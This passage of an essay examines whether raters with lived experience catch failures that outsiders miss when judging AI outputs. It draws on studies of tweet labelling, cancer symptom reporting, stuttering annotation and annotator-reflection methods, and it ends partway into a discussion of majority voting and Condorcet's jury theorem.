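| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Insider 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Insider 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The groups used the labels "loss" and "substance use" about equally often, but the insiders used "aggression" several times as often as the students did. In about 95% of the groups' disagreements about aggression, the insiders applied the label and the students did not. Both students applied it far less often than either insider. One of the students was African American, so a developer who used race as a proxy for lived experience would have counted her as an insider.

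Many of the disagreements concerned hand gestures. The groups disagreed about aggression on 42% of the 572 tweets that showed a gesture, but on only about 9% of the rest. In interviews, the insiders explained that "throwing up" a gang's sign expresses affiliation, while "throwing down" the sign expresses disrespect. But a gesture did not significantly change the chance that either student would call a tweet aggressive. As we would expect from a standpoint gap, anyone who had only the students' labels would have had no reason to think that gestures mattered, and Patton and colleagues say that hiring more raters without local knowledge probably wouldn't have revealed it either.

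The students also agreed with each other on more tweets than the insiders did (94% compared with 87% for aggression), but mostly because both students hardly ever used the label. The correlation between the students' labels, which partly corrects for this, was 0.23, compared with 0.54 for the insiders.

The interviews suggest that some of the other differences were closer to information gaps. One insider identified a handmade card as the kind prisoners send, and labelled the tweet as loss. An outsider who learned what such cards look like could recognise the next one. Both insiders recognised a set of hand-drawn faces as local rappers who had been killed. An outsider who learned this would understand that drawing but still not recognise drawings of other people.

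### How far the Chicago comparison goes

Four people are too few to represent insiders or trained outsiders in general. The insiders disagreed with each other on 29% of the tweets with gestures, and sometimes admitted in the interviews that they had picked the wrong label by accident. They had worked quickly, returning the whole set within 48 hours on average.

Patton and colleagues also had no verified labels to compare against. They did not ask the people who wrote the tweets what they had meant, or check which tweets came before violence, and they doubt that each tweet has a single correct label. The study therefore cannot show how many of the insiders' additional labels were right.

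The two groups also had different things at stake. Patton and colleagues suggest that the insiders may label more content as aggressive to keep their community safe, because a missed threat could cost the life of someone they know. For a student, the same mistake is a minor inconvenience. The students may also have been reluctant to confirm a stereotype about young Black people. Both explanations concern the threshold for calling a tweet aggressive rather than the ability to recognise aggression. (A low threshold has its own dangers. Patton and colleagues cite a case in New York in which misread gestures on Facebook contributed to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime.)

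A difference in threshold doesn't easily explain the pattern with gestures, though. Students told to flag anything doubtful would probably have flagged more tweets with handguns, which accounted for more than half of their disagreements with each other about aggression, but they would have had no particular reason to flag more gestures. Still, the students called only about 54 and 89 tweets aggressive, so a weak link between gestures and the students' labels could have gone undetected.

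Pictures of joints produced the opposite pattern. When the groups disagreed about substance use on a tweet that showed a joint, the students had nearly always chosen the label. So the insiders were not simply readier to use every label. Recognising a joint takes no local knowledge, so the insiders presumably saw it too, but they may have thought that a joint in the corner of a photograph didn't make the tweet *about* drugs. Only the students had trained in how to apply the labels, so some of the disagreement about aggression could also come from different ideas of what the label was for.

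### Activists, academics and crowdworkers

Outsiders can also object too often. *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compared how feminist and anti-racism activists and unselected crowdworkers labeled 6,909 tweets. The crowd's majority label was "racism" for about 400 tweets (5.80%), while the activists chose that label for about 100 (1.41%). The crowd also applied the "sexism" label more often, to 19.00% of tweets compared with the activists' 13.08%.

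If the activists were right, most of the crowd's racism labels were false alarms. A person who doesn't recognise a quotation, a joke or a community's way of talking may take harmless words for an attack, as the example of the Lil Durk lyrics shows. In *ModelCitizens*, outsiders likewise called some posts about a group toxic when insiders found them harmless.

But the activists' labels can't be assumed correct. Waseem describes the activists as people with theoretical and applied knowledge of hate speech, which someone can gain by study and campaigning as well as by being a target. They labelled tweets using a list of tests from earlier research, and could skip any tweet they were unsure about. The crowdworkers saw only tweets the activists had labelled, and couldn't skip any. Waseem doesn't make clear whether the crowdworkers also had the list of tests. If they didn't, part of the difference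 between the two groups' labels may come from the instructions.

Waseem also trained classifiers, programs that predict the label of a tweet, and concluded that those trained on the activists' labels performed better. The classifiers were scored on F1, which falls when a classifier misses items or raises false alarms. The best one that used a single type of information about the tweets scored 91.55 out of 100 with the activists' labels and 86.46 with the crowd's. However, each classifier was tested on labels from the same group that supplied its training labels, so the result shows that the activists' labels were easier to predict but doesn't establish that they were more accurate.

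Even that advantage is partly due to how rarely the activists labeled anything racist or sexist. A program that always answered "neither racist nor sexist" would score 77.77 on the activists' labels and 70.84 on the crowd's. The classifier trained on the crowd's labels beat this baseline by 15.6 points, slightly more than the 13.8 points for the one trained on the activists' labels.

Waseem then tried the system on an older collection of tweets, which Waseem and a co-author had labelled themselves. It did about as well as an earlier system at separating hate speech from other tweets (70.05 against 69.94), but much worse when it also had to distinguish racism from sexism (53.43 against 73.89). The older labels agreed poorly with both the activists' and the crowd's labels on the tweets they shared, so that collection isn't a neutral standard either. These scores don't establish that activists'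 perspectives led to "better aligned models", which is what Díaz and colleagues cite Waseem's study as showing.

When Waseem counted only the tweets on which the crowdworkers were unanimous, agreement between the crowd and the activists rose from a kappa of 0.34 to 0.70. Waseem therefore suggested that experts could concentrate on the tweets that the crowdworkers disagreed about. This would save money and spare the activists much unpleasant reading, but they would not see failures that every crowdworker had missed.

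In *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media* (2017), Liu, Homan and colleagues gave each of 2,000 tweets to five crowdworkers to label as suicidal thoughts, supportive messages, reactions to news or films, or other uses of suicide-related words. All five agreed on only 415 tweets. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, labelled the remaining 1,585.

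The experts agreed on 1,042 of these tweets, with a kappa of 0.523. The crowd's majority label matched theirs on 871 of the 1,042, or about 84%. The crowd matched the experts on 47 of the 56 tweets that both experts considered suicidal. That is a respectable result for untrained people, but in practice the nine misses could matter more than all the other disagreements.

The comparison leaves out the tweets on which the experts disagreed, which were probably the hardest, and the 415 unanimous tweets, because the experts never read them. Liu and colleagues assumed that the unanimous labels were reliable and thought that unanimous mistakes would be very rare, but did not check. They also did not choose any raters for having had suicidal thoughts. The study therefore compares a crowd with academics and cannot show whether people with lived experience would have read the tweets differently.

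### What doctors miss and patients report

Cancer treatment offers a better test of what patients and doctors each notice, because patients can report their own side effects and researchers can track how the patients fare later. *Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment* (Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues, 2015) used data on 1,090 patients from three drug trials. Doctors recorded side effects on a checklist after each treatment cycle, and patients answered a questionnaire about how they had been.

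When patients reported a side effect, the doctors had often recorded none:

| Side effect | Missed by doctors, all patients who reported it | Missed by doctors, patients who reported it as "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of appetite | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Constipation | 69.3% | 44.2% |
| Hair loss | 65.2% | 42.7% |
| Diarrhoea | 50.8% | 24.1% |
| Vomiting | 47.3% | 13.0% |
| Nausea | 40.7% | 25.8% |

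Doctors sometimes recorded a side effect that the patient did not report, most often vomiting (107 patients) and nausea (100). This was probably partly because patients reported only on the past week, while doctors had to cover the whole cycle of three or four weeks. Nausea and vomiting tend to be worst in the first days after treatment, so patients asked about the whole cycle would probably have reported more, and the doctors' record would have looked even worse.

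Doctors recorded no hair loss for more than four in ten of the chemotherapy patients who said they had lost "very much" hair. A doctor can see that a patient has lost hair without having lost any themselves, so some of these doctors must have noticed and not written it down. This makes it doubtful that doctors miss these side effects because they have never had chemotherapy.

Di Maio and colleagues' explanations mostly concern attention and communication. Doctors may pay less attention to problems that are mild or wouldn't change the treatment. They may leave out effects they expect or blame on the cancer. They may ask only in general terms how the patient has been, and patients may not repeat what they have already put on a questionnaire. Details may also get lost between a patient's file and the trial's form. The oncologist Ethan Basch similarly says in Healio's *Electronic symptom reporting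 reduces ED visits, improves quality of life* (2025) that doctors forget to ask, while patients are reluctant to raise a symptom or assume it is normal.

Most of this is an information gap. A doctor who has been through chemotherapy knows what the nausea is like, but still has to ask whether a particular patient has it. Lived experience might help the doctor remember to ask, or notice that a patient is understating a symptom. Di Maio and colleagues did not compare doctors who had been cancer patients with doctors who hadn't, so we can't tell from their results whether it does.

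Clinicians still leave out or under-grade symptoms that patients report. *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors* (2026), on a newer type of cancer drug, found that the proportion of cases in which the patient reported a symptom and the doctor did not ranged from 13.0% for vomiting to 70.2% for joint pain. *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity in early-stage breast cancer* (2026) found that clinicians graded symptoms lower than patients did at rates from 4.6% for vomiting to 70.8% for mucositis, a painful inflammation that often affects the mouth. Vomiting had the lowest figure in both studies, but perhaps only because fewer patients vomited.

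### Whose reports predict what happens

*Adverse symptom event reporting by patients vs clinicians* (Basch, Jia and colleagues, 2009) compared patients' and clinicians' reports with what happened to the patients later. At each visit, 163 people with lung cancer and their clinicians independently rated the same six symptoms and how well the patient was functioning overall.

Patients generally reported symptoms earlier and more often than clinicians did. But the clinicians' ratings of fatigue, nausea, constipation and overall functioning were significantly associated with death and emergency visits, while the patients' ratings were not. The patients' ratings corresponded more closely to scores for their daily health.

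Neither group was better overall. Clinicians may have reported only symptoms that looked dangerous, or let scans and blood tests influence their reports. Patients had an advantage on the daily health scores, because such scores come from questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. Basch and colleagues call the two perspectives complementary. A developer who tested raters against outcomes would also have to choose which outcome to use, since a doctor might be better at predicting which advice will put a wheelchair user in hospital, and an experienced wheelchair user at predicting which advice will make daily life miserable.

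People sometimes cite a later trial as evidence that patients know best. In *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring*, Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 766 people starting chemotherapy for advanced cancer to one of two groups. One group regularly reported 12 common symptoms through a website. A nurse received an email if a symptom was severe or getting worse, and the oncologist saw a summary at each visit. The other group had usual care, in which patients discussed symptoms at appointments and could telephone in between.

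Median survival was 31.2 months among patients who used the website and 26.0 months in the other group. Nurses responded to 77% of the alerts with an action such as telephone advice, medication or a change of dose. Patients in the website group also stayed on chemotherapy longer, which may have contributed to the difference in survival. The trial took place at a single cancer centre, and its main purpose was to measure quality of life. The researchers decided to compare survival only later, though before they analysed the data.

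The trial tested a way of reporting symptoms. In both groups, patients could feel their symptoms and clinicians could examine the patients, but only one group was regularly asked about each symptom through a website that alerted a nurse to the worst answers. No group had clinicians ask the same 12 questions as often, so the trial can't show that patients perceive their symptoms more accurately than a clinician who asks about them. Nurses and doctors, not the patients, decided what to do about a symptom.

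A larger trial did not find the same effect on survival. Basch, Schrag and colleagues, in *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment* (2025), assigned 52 cancer practices to weekly symptom surveys or usual care and enrolled 1,191 patients. The risk of death was practically the same in both groups (ratio 0.99). But patients who filled in the surveys made fewer emergency visits in the first year, an average of 1.02 against 1.30. Their physical function also took longer to deteriorate, a median of 12.6 months against 8.5.

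Asking patients directly seems to help them, even if it doesn't prolong their lives. The closest equivalent in AI oversight would be to ask people who received an assistant's advice how it turned out. That could reveal failures no rater had noticed, but only after someone had received the advice. Choosing raters with lived experience is an attempt to catch these failures earlier, but neither trial tested anything like it.

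### Clinician panels at OpenAI

AI companies also have to decide who should judge answers to people in mental distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with this work by writing ideal responses, analysing and rating the models' responses, and advising on the general approach.

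Psychiatrists and psychologists in the network reviewed more than 1,800 responses about serious mental health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

How good that agreement is depends on how often the clinicians approved the responses. If two clinicians each approved half of them, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the reported figures would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI gives the raw percentages and describes the reliability as "fair". Clinicians with similar credentials evidently disagree about many of these responses, so a credential alone isn't enough to establish what a good response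 is.

OpenAI continued to rely on the network in 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that help a model connect a request with warning signs from earlier conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists with expertise in forensic psychology, suicide prevention and self-harm advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much it should cover and how long to use it. This time OpenAI gives no figure for agreement between the experts.

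Neither announcement mentions OpenAI recruiting anyone for their own experience of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Some of the clinicians may well have had this experience, but OpenAI describes them only by profession and speciality.

Clinicians are a sensible choice for much of this work. They have seen many patients, whereas someone who has had one episode of psychosis mainly knows that one, and may remember it poorly. Clinicians are also more likely to know which warning signs tend to come before a crisis. But an assistant's reply has to make sense to the person reading it. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model replies that this is impossible, offers a breathing exercise and suggests talking to a professional. Someone who has held such a belief might be able to say whether they would have read past the first line.

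People with that experience could be wrong about this too, and those well enough to join a panel may differ from those in crisis now. To find out whether panel members notice anything clinicians miss, OpenAI could have both groups rate the same responses and compare their ratings with what users did next, such as whether they contacted a helpline or stopped replying.

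## What experience teaches, and how much of it outsiders can learn

A company that asks people who have had psychosis to judge an assistant's replies hopes they know something that its clinicians don't. Whether the clinicians could learn it depends on what kind of thing it is. Gautam, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, sort lived experience by area of life, such as health or a person's sense of self. For choosing and training raters, it is more useful to sort it by what it gives the person who has it. Years in a manual wheelchair give someone at least four things:

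- *Cues.* A bag hanging from the push handles is a warning sign.
- *Concepts.* Wheelchair users call a chair "tippy" if it goes over backwards easily, and anyone who has the word will naturally ask how tippy a chair becomes with shopping on the back.
- *A sense of the stakes.* A fall can break a wrist, and a person who pushes their own wheels can't get around with a broken wrist.
- *Knowledge of what it feels like* when the front wheels leave the ground.

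An outsider might learn any of these from a page of notes, or might need weeks of examples and correction. Researchers don't seem to have fully compared insiders with briefed outsiders on new items, but they have tested parts of that comparison.

### Cues

Some phrases in African American English sound rude to people who don't speak it. "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday", but a public tool for scoring the toxicity of comments gave the first sentence 95% and the second 6%. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. A classifier trained on one collection flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users.

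An experiment then tested whether telling raters about a tweet's dialect would change their ratings. Three separate groups of crowdworkers rated the same 1,351 tweets. The first saw only the tweets. The second also saw each tweet's likely dialect, as estimated by a program, and was told to treat it as a hint about the writer's race. The third was told to consider the writer's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, raters in the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. The race instructions significantly changed how often raters found these tweets offensive themselves, but the dialect note did not.

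A short note can therefore change what raters think a phrase means to other people, but it is less clear that the note made them more accurate. The sample deliberately included tweets that earlier raters had considered offensive, and ratings would fall equally whether raters had learned to tell a greeting from an insult or had become more lenient towards everything in the dialect. Sap and colleagues also point out that three-quarters of their raters were white and that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Because the raters had the note in front of them for every tweet, the experiment doesn't show whether they could have recognised the dialect later without it.

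Recordings of people who stutter show how much insiders can put into words. The largest English dataset of stuttered speech, Sep-28k, consists of three-second clips from podcasts. Its raters, who apparently did not stutter, had trained on written descriptions and sample clips. Two researchers who do stutter later checked 2,621 clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter of them. Most of the changes removed false alarms. For example, the original majority label indicated a prolonged sound in 288 clips where the researchers heard none, and missed a prolonged sound in only 35 clips.

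In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, Tang, Li and Wu (2026) aimed to write better annotation guidelines with people who stutter. Charan, an AI researcher who took part, thought the original raters had followed a "rigid playbook" in which every "um" and every pause counted as stuttering. Charan and the other participants could explain many of the cues they used. A long "um" from someone considering a question is just thinking, but a strained voice suggests a stutter. During a block, when a speaker tries to say a word and can't, the teeth or vocal cords may make small sounds. A speaker who wants to avoid a difficult word may talk fast and then drag out the word before it. Charan compared a block to bumping repeatedly against a jammed door, and a prolonged sound to slowly pushing open a heavy one.

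Other cues were harder to explain. Charan listened to people's breathing but could not describe a way to measure it. Jia, a speech therapist who stutters, advised raters not to give breathing much weight, because people sometimes use it to avoid a stutter. Wu, who also stutters, replied that someone who covers up a stutter is still stuttering. In another recording, Charan heard a brief block, but Wu heard only a repeated "s", even after replaying it.

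Four speakers then reviewed the labels on their own recordings. Two found stutters that both annotators had missed. A third said that a passage that sounded like repetition was a block, because her blocks sound like that. Other people who stutter couldn't have known that without asking her, so it is closer to a fact about one speaker than to a cue they share.

The finished guidelines list the cues but warn raters not to treat them as strict rules. Tang and colleagues did not test whether outsiders label more accurately with the guidelines than without them. Their best evidence that outsiders can learn comes from Rong, a participant who had trained annotators who don't stutter and estimated that their labels were consistent in roughly 80% of cases. Where insiders disagree about what they hear, as Charan and Wu did, there may be no agreed cue to teach.

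A guideline also includes only the cues that someone thought to mention. In Chicago, hand gestures had little effect on the trained students' labels.

### Concepts

In the early 1970s, many women had bosses who groped them or pressed them for sex, but English had no common name for this. The philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses the case of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University because of a professor's advances and applied for unemployment benefits. When the claim form asked why she had left, Wood struggled to describe what had happened and gave personal reasons, and the office rejected her claim. Activists who took up her case settled on the term "sexual harassment".

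Fricker uses Wood's case as an example of hermeneutical injustice, the harm of lacking a shared concept for one's own experience. Fricker counts the gap as an injustice when it exists partly because people like Wood have had little say in law, journalism and other fields that shape the language. A missing concept can cause a rater to overlook a failure even when the gap is not an injustice.

Labelling schemes can have the same defect as Wood's form. Suppose raters must label messages drafted by an assistant as "threat", "insult", "sexually explicit" or "none of these". A manager asks for a note to a junior colleague, and the draft mentions that having dinner with him would help her promotion. A rater may understand what is going on and still have to choose "none of these". A model trained on that label will learn to treat the message as harmless. Agreement statistics won't reveal the problem,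 because raters will have chosen the same label whether or not they understood the message.

A comment box would let raters report what the categories leave out. In the stuttering sessions, one speaker wanted a label for silence, because a person can be stuck on a word without making any sound. Jia heard what she called a prolongation "infused with repetition", but the scheme had no label for the mixture.

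How a developer can find a missing concept depends on whether anyone has it yet. Soldiers and the clinicians who treat them use "moral injury" to mean lasting distress at having done, or failed to prevent, something the person believes was wrong. A scheme that sorts veterans' messages into fear, grief and anger has no category for it, and a rater who reads the distress as fear might approve a reply telling the veteran the danger is over. The developer can fix this by asking veterans. But in Wood's time, a panel of women would have had no word to offer. Some might have felt uneasy about the manager's note without being able to say why. Women developed the concept by comparing their experiences, which raters can't do if each labels alone.

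Once a concept has a name, outsiders can learn it. Judges and personnel managers who have never been harassed apply the concept of sexual harassment in their work. They may still disagree about whether a half-joking compliment between colleagues is harassment, because a person can know what harassment is without knowing every cue for recognising it.

### A sense of the stakes

Outsiders can learn much about the stakes from a plain description of the harm a failure causes. A rater who knows the stakes but not the cues can partly compensate by flagging anything doubtful, such as the small table at the veterans' dinner.

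Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) found that people who have been through a hardship can be harsher than others towards someone who fails to cope with it, even though we might expect them to judge its seriousness best. In one of the five studies in their paper, *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, 54 people who had signed up to jump into icy water read a story about Pat, who waits in the cold in his swimming trunks, decides he can't bear it and goes home. The researchers randomly assigned them to read it either before jumping or in the week afterwards. Those who had already jumped judged Pat more harshly.

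Quartz's *The science of empathy* describes another of the studies, which asked 323 people online about a bullied teenager. Those who had been bullied felt more compassion than others did for a teenager who coped, but less for one who lashed out violently. But the people Ruttan and colleagues asked to predict such reactions expected those who had endured a hardship to be the kindest judges of someone who failed to endure it.

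Ruttan and colleagues offer two reasons why people who have been through a hardship may judge others harshly for struggling with it. People remember the circumstances of a painful time, and even how bad it was compared with other times, but they can't bring the feeling back at will, so they underestimate its force. They also know that they got through it. Both make the hardship look easier to overcome than it was. Consistent with this, people still going through a hardship did not judge as harshly.

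Other research links suffering to greater kindness. Ruttan and colleagues themselves cite one study in which adults who had had acne felt more compassion for a teenager with acne, and another in which people abused as children said they would be more likely to step in if they saw a child being abused. Lim and DeSteno (2015), in *Suffering and Compassion*, surveyed 224 people online and found that those who had been through more severe adversity reported more empathy, which was associated with more compassion. More compassionate people also gave more of their pay to the Red Cross. A laboratory study of 51 students linked compassion to helping a stranger who said he felt ill. These are correlations, so they don't show that adversity made anyone kinder.

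Both sets of findings can be true. Most of the kindness was for people who were still struggling or unwell, and the harshness was for people who had given up or behaved badly. Assistants often have to answer people in the second group. Suppose a pupil who has stopped going to school because of bullies asks an assistant what to do. It replies that plenty of people get through this and so will they. A rater who got through bullying might approve of the reply, while someone who was never bullied might find it cold. This is a guess, because none of these studies asked anyone to judge advice. But it gives developers a reason to ask raters whether they had the experience, how long ago it was, and how it ended.

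### What it feels like

Frank Jackson's Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul applies a similar idea to life choices, arguing that some experiences teach us something we couldn't have learned without having them. Tasting a durian for the first time is a small example. Having a child is a large one, and it can also change what a person cares about. Paul concludes that people can't make such a choice rationally in the usual way, by imagining how each outcome would be for them and picking the better one.

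One reply is that prospective parents can ask people who already have children. Paul objects that relying only on other people's reports means setting aside their own point of view in a decision about their own life. This objection hardly applies to an overseer, who is judging whether an answer will serve somebody else. A childless rater can check advice for new parents against what new parents report without giving up a say in their own life.

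An overseer also needs only to recognise bad outputs, which is a smaller task than knowing what an experience is like. If Mary had a device that measured wavelengths of light, she could pick out unripe tomatoes without having seen red. A rater who has never had a migraine can reject an on-screen symptom diary if they have learned to check whether a form requires people to look at a screen during an attack.

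Raters without lived experience can miss a failure when nobody has written the relevant rule. Suppose an assistant suggests waiting out a migraine in a scented bath. The rater's notes mention light and concentration but not smell, so the rater approves. Someone whose migraines get worse with strong smells would object at once, even if they had never thought about scented baths before, because they can work out new cues from their experience. This is the best argument that how an experience feels matters, and it is close to what Walter and Mossner claim about harassment. But if Ruttan and colleagues are right that people can't bring old distress back at will, someone whose last attack was twenty years ago may also be working mainly from remembered facts.

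This part of experience seems most necessary for spotting errors in descriptions of a feeling, such as a leaflet that tells a woman expecting her first baby what contractions are like. An outsider could still compare the leaflet with fifty mothers' accounts and notice if it contradicted most of them. So a rater probably never needs to have had the feeling if they can consult people who have. Without such accounts or anyone to ask, an outsider would have to guess whether the leaflet was accurate.

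Paul also points out that experience can change people's values, which makes insiders' judgments harder to interpret. A rater who becomes a parent may start to reject advice about returning to work early that they used to approve. They may have learned how tired new parents are, or they may now want different things. A developer who treats every such change as a correction will sometimes mistake a parent's preferences for facts and teach them to the model.

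### Imagining another view and asking for it

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) suggests that telling outsiders to imagine themselves in the user's place, though easy, may not prepare them. In its 25 experiments, people judged emotions from photographs of eyes or from postures, tried to tell fake smiles from real ones, or predicted what a spouse or a stranger would like. Imagining the other person's perspective made them slightly less accurate overall, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Of 336 people surveyed before the experiments, about 68% thought this kind of instruction would help with various tests of understanding others.

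The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 opinion statements, on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements. A control group used whatever strategy they liked.

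| Preparation | Exactly right, out of 20 | Average error, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice of strategy | 4.90 | 1.46 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 3.95 | 1.71 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 7.43 and 6.35 | 1.15 and 1.21 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.60 | 0.88 |

People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The statements were deliberately unrelated, so an answer about one gave little help with the others. What people learn from living with a disability or an illness is probably more connected, and a conversation about why a rucksack is dangerous could well help a rater spot a badly placed oxygen bottle. Still, the result gives developers a reason to ask insiders about a wide range of situations.

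People also didn't realise how much asking had helped them. Those who had asked rated their confidence no higher than the others did. On average, people thought they had predicted about 14 of the 20 answers exactly, but they had predicted about 6. If raters are like these couples, a developer can't rely on them to know when they need to ask.

The experiments don't show that telling raters to imagine the user's situation is useless, because even the control groups had to predict what someone else thought and so were already considering another mind. Eyal and colleagues accept that imagining another person's view might lead people to use knowledge they have but would otherwise overlook. Asking a rater to picture filling in the symptom diary during a migraine might therefore be enough if the rater has read about the condition, but it wouldn't help one who had never learned that light becomes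 painful.

Eyal and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers in which people guessed someone's emotional reactions to a series of pictures. Their guesses were much more accurate when they saw the pictures themselves than when they watched the person's face. Being in the same situation can evidently teach people a lot, if the situation really is the same. Eyal and colleagues give the example of a sighted person who walks around a room in a blindfold and learns little about being blind from birth.

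### Bringing a rater's own experience to mind

Most of the methods so far give outsiders someone else's knowledge. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, instead tried to get raters to think about their own experience before they started work. Their procedure, AXLE, is based on the idea that recording a rater's demographics doesn't ensure that the rater uses what they know.

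The raters were 104 people living in Canada or the United States, recruited through a crowdwork platform. Each rated ten of 30 invented social media posts about immigration, religion or gender. The researchers chose posts that contained no slurs and could pass as ordinary opinion, but that someone with direct experience might read differently. One example was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Half the raters had experience that matched their topic, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion.

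Sixty raters went through AXLE before they labelled anything:

1. They read a short description of a public dispute, such as a town meeting about housing for undocumented migrants. The description took no side.
2. A language model asked them, one question at a time and for at most five turns, how their own lives related to the subject. It steered the conversation across seven areas, including where they grew up, language, work and money, and disability, without naming the areas.
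3. The model turned the conversation into a first-person account, 174 words long on average. The rater reviewed it and could reopen it while labelling.

The other 44 raters skipped these steps. Everyone then rated how harmful each post was from 1 to 5, explained each rating in at least 50 words, and said how relevant their own identity or experience had felt.

Raters who had the conversation gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the others. They chose "clearly harmful" 17.3% of the time, against 9.5%. They also found the posts more relevant to themselves (3.35 against 2.94). The averages for harm were as follows:

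| Raters | No conversation | Conversation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With matching experience | 2.88 | 3.16 | 0.28 |
| Without matching experience | 2.68 | 3.08 | 0.40 |

Recruiting people for their experience made no significant difference to the harm ratings, while the conversation did. The conversation raised ratings more among people without the matching experience, but the two increases differ by only 0.12 points and each average comes from 22 to 30 people, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

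Agreement fell, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.111 to 0.066. Both values are close to chance, as one would expect for posts chosen to divide people. The researchers also calculated the entropy of the labels for each post, a measure of how widely they are spread:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of raters who chose label $i$. Entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same label and about 2.32 if the five labels are equally common. It averaged 2.05 with the conversation and 1.88 without it. In the immigration group, however, which contained more than half of the raters, alpha rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096. The fall in agreement came from the religion and gender groups, where each comparison involved 12 raters on either side.

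The raters' explanations changed too. In a sample of 24 raters, 51% of the explanations from those who had the conversation drew on personal experience, group membership or familiarity with how people talk about the subject, compared with 21% of the others'. The share that cited only the literal wording fell from 41% to 13%. Raters without the matching experience often drew on a different part of their lives. Some of the men who judged posts about gender wrote about class or the region where they grew up.

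A man who thinks about his working-class childhood does not acquire a woman's experience, so AXLE probably does not close a standpoint gap in the strict sense. His childhood may help him recognise a put-down, or it may suggest a false parallel. The study can't show which, because it has no criterion for whether a post was harmful. It also included no plainly harmless posts, so the averages would have risen in the same way if the conversation had merely lowered raters' threshold for calling anything harmful.

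Raters may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Munir and colleagues argue that the fall in agreement counts against this, since raters trying to please them would have changed their ratings in the same direction. This is weak evidence, because if only some raters had done so, their ratings would have moved away from the others' and agreement would still have fallen.

Another problem is that many of the posts express common political opinions. One defends separate sports for women. In another, the writer says their grandparents waited years to immigrate legally and asks why others should skip the line. A reader may know exactly how such arguments can hurt people and still think them fair, and an immigrant who waited for years may agree with the second one *because* of that experience. On posts like these, a conversation about a rater's life could bring out their values as much as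 their knowledge.

The model's accounts were not always faithful, either. The researchers checked 12 of them against the conversations and found that five contained something the rater had not said or had not put that way. Two of the 12 raters ended all ten explanations with the same sentence. Munir and colleagues call the study preliminary and acknowledge that a tool that shifts harm ratings could be used to produce whatever ratings its owner wants.

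### Asking raters what they might be missing

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to reflect while they labelled, which they call reflexive annotating. Thirty crowdworkers first described how their ethnicity, gender and physical or mental abilities had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements (one for a secretary job, one for beauty products), highlighted the passages that had influenced them, and tagged each passage with the parts of their identity that seemed relevant. Five of them also gave interviews.

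Some raters became more aware of what they couldn't judge. One woman wrote that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook disabled people's needs. The rater who approved the rucksack could have benefited from this awareness, but knowing that one overlooks disability in general doesn't help much in noticing the bag on that chair.

Another woman first rated the job advertisement "very fair". When she looked at it again, she objected to its demand for native English speakers, which would exclude completely fluent bilingual people. Reflecting on her identity may have helped her notice the problem, or she may just have needed a second reading. We can't tell which, because Arzberger and colleagues had no control group that reread the text without thinking about identity.

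Some raters found the exercise upsetting. One man found it painful to remember his childhood efforts to fit in, and a woman felt guilty about the advantages of being white. Other raters wrote very little. One man explained a passage with the single word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision to hold back, but raters rushing through a task that paid £9 an hour would give much the same answers.

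People with the most relevant experience may also have the most painful memories, so prompts that ask raters to recall a bad experience could be hardest on the raters a developer most needs. If an insider can explain a cue once for a written guideline, the developer doesn't have to ask every later rater to recall such an experience to find it.

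## How majority votes discard correct minority judgements, and alternative voting rules

Developers can lose the benefit of recruiting insiders if they combine everyone's labels by majority vote. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 48 used a simple majority rule. To settle disagreements, developers brought in extra annotators for another 27 datasets and held meetings for eight. For nine, they discarded the disputed items, which would include any item that only the insiders had flagged.

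### The jury theorem

The best-known argument for majority voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and each member independently picks the correct one with probability $p$. If the number of voters $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

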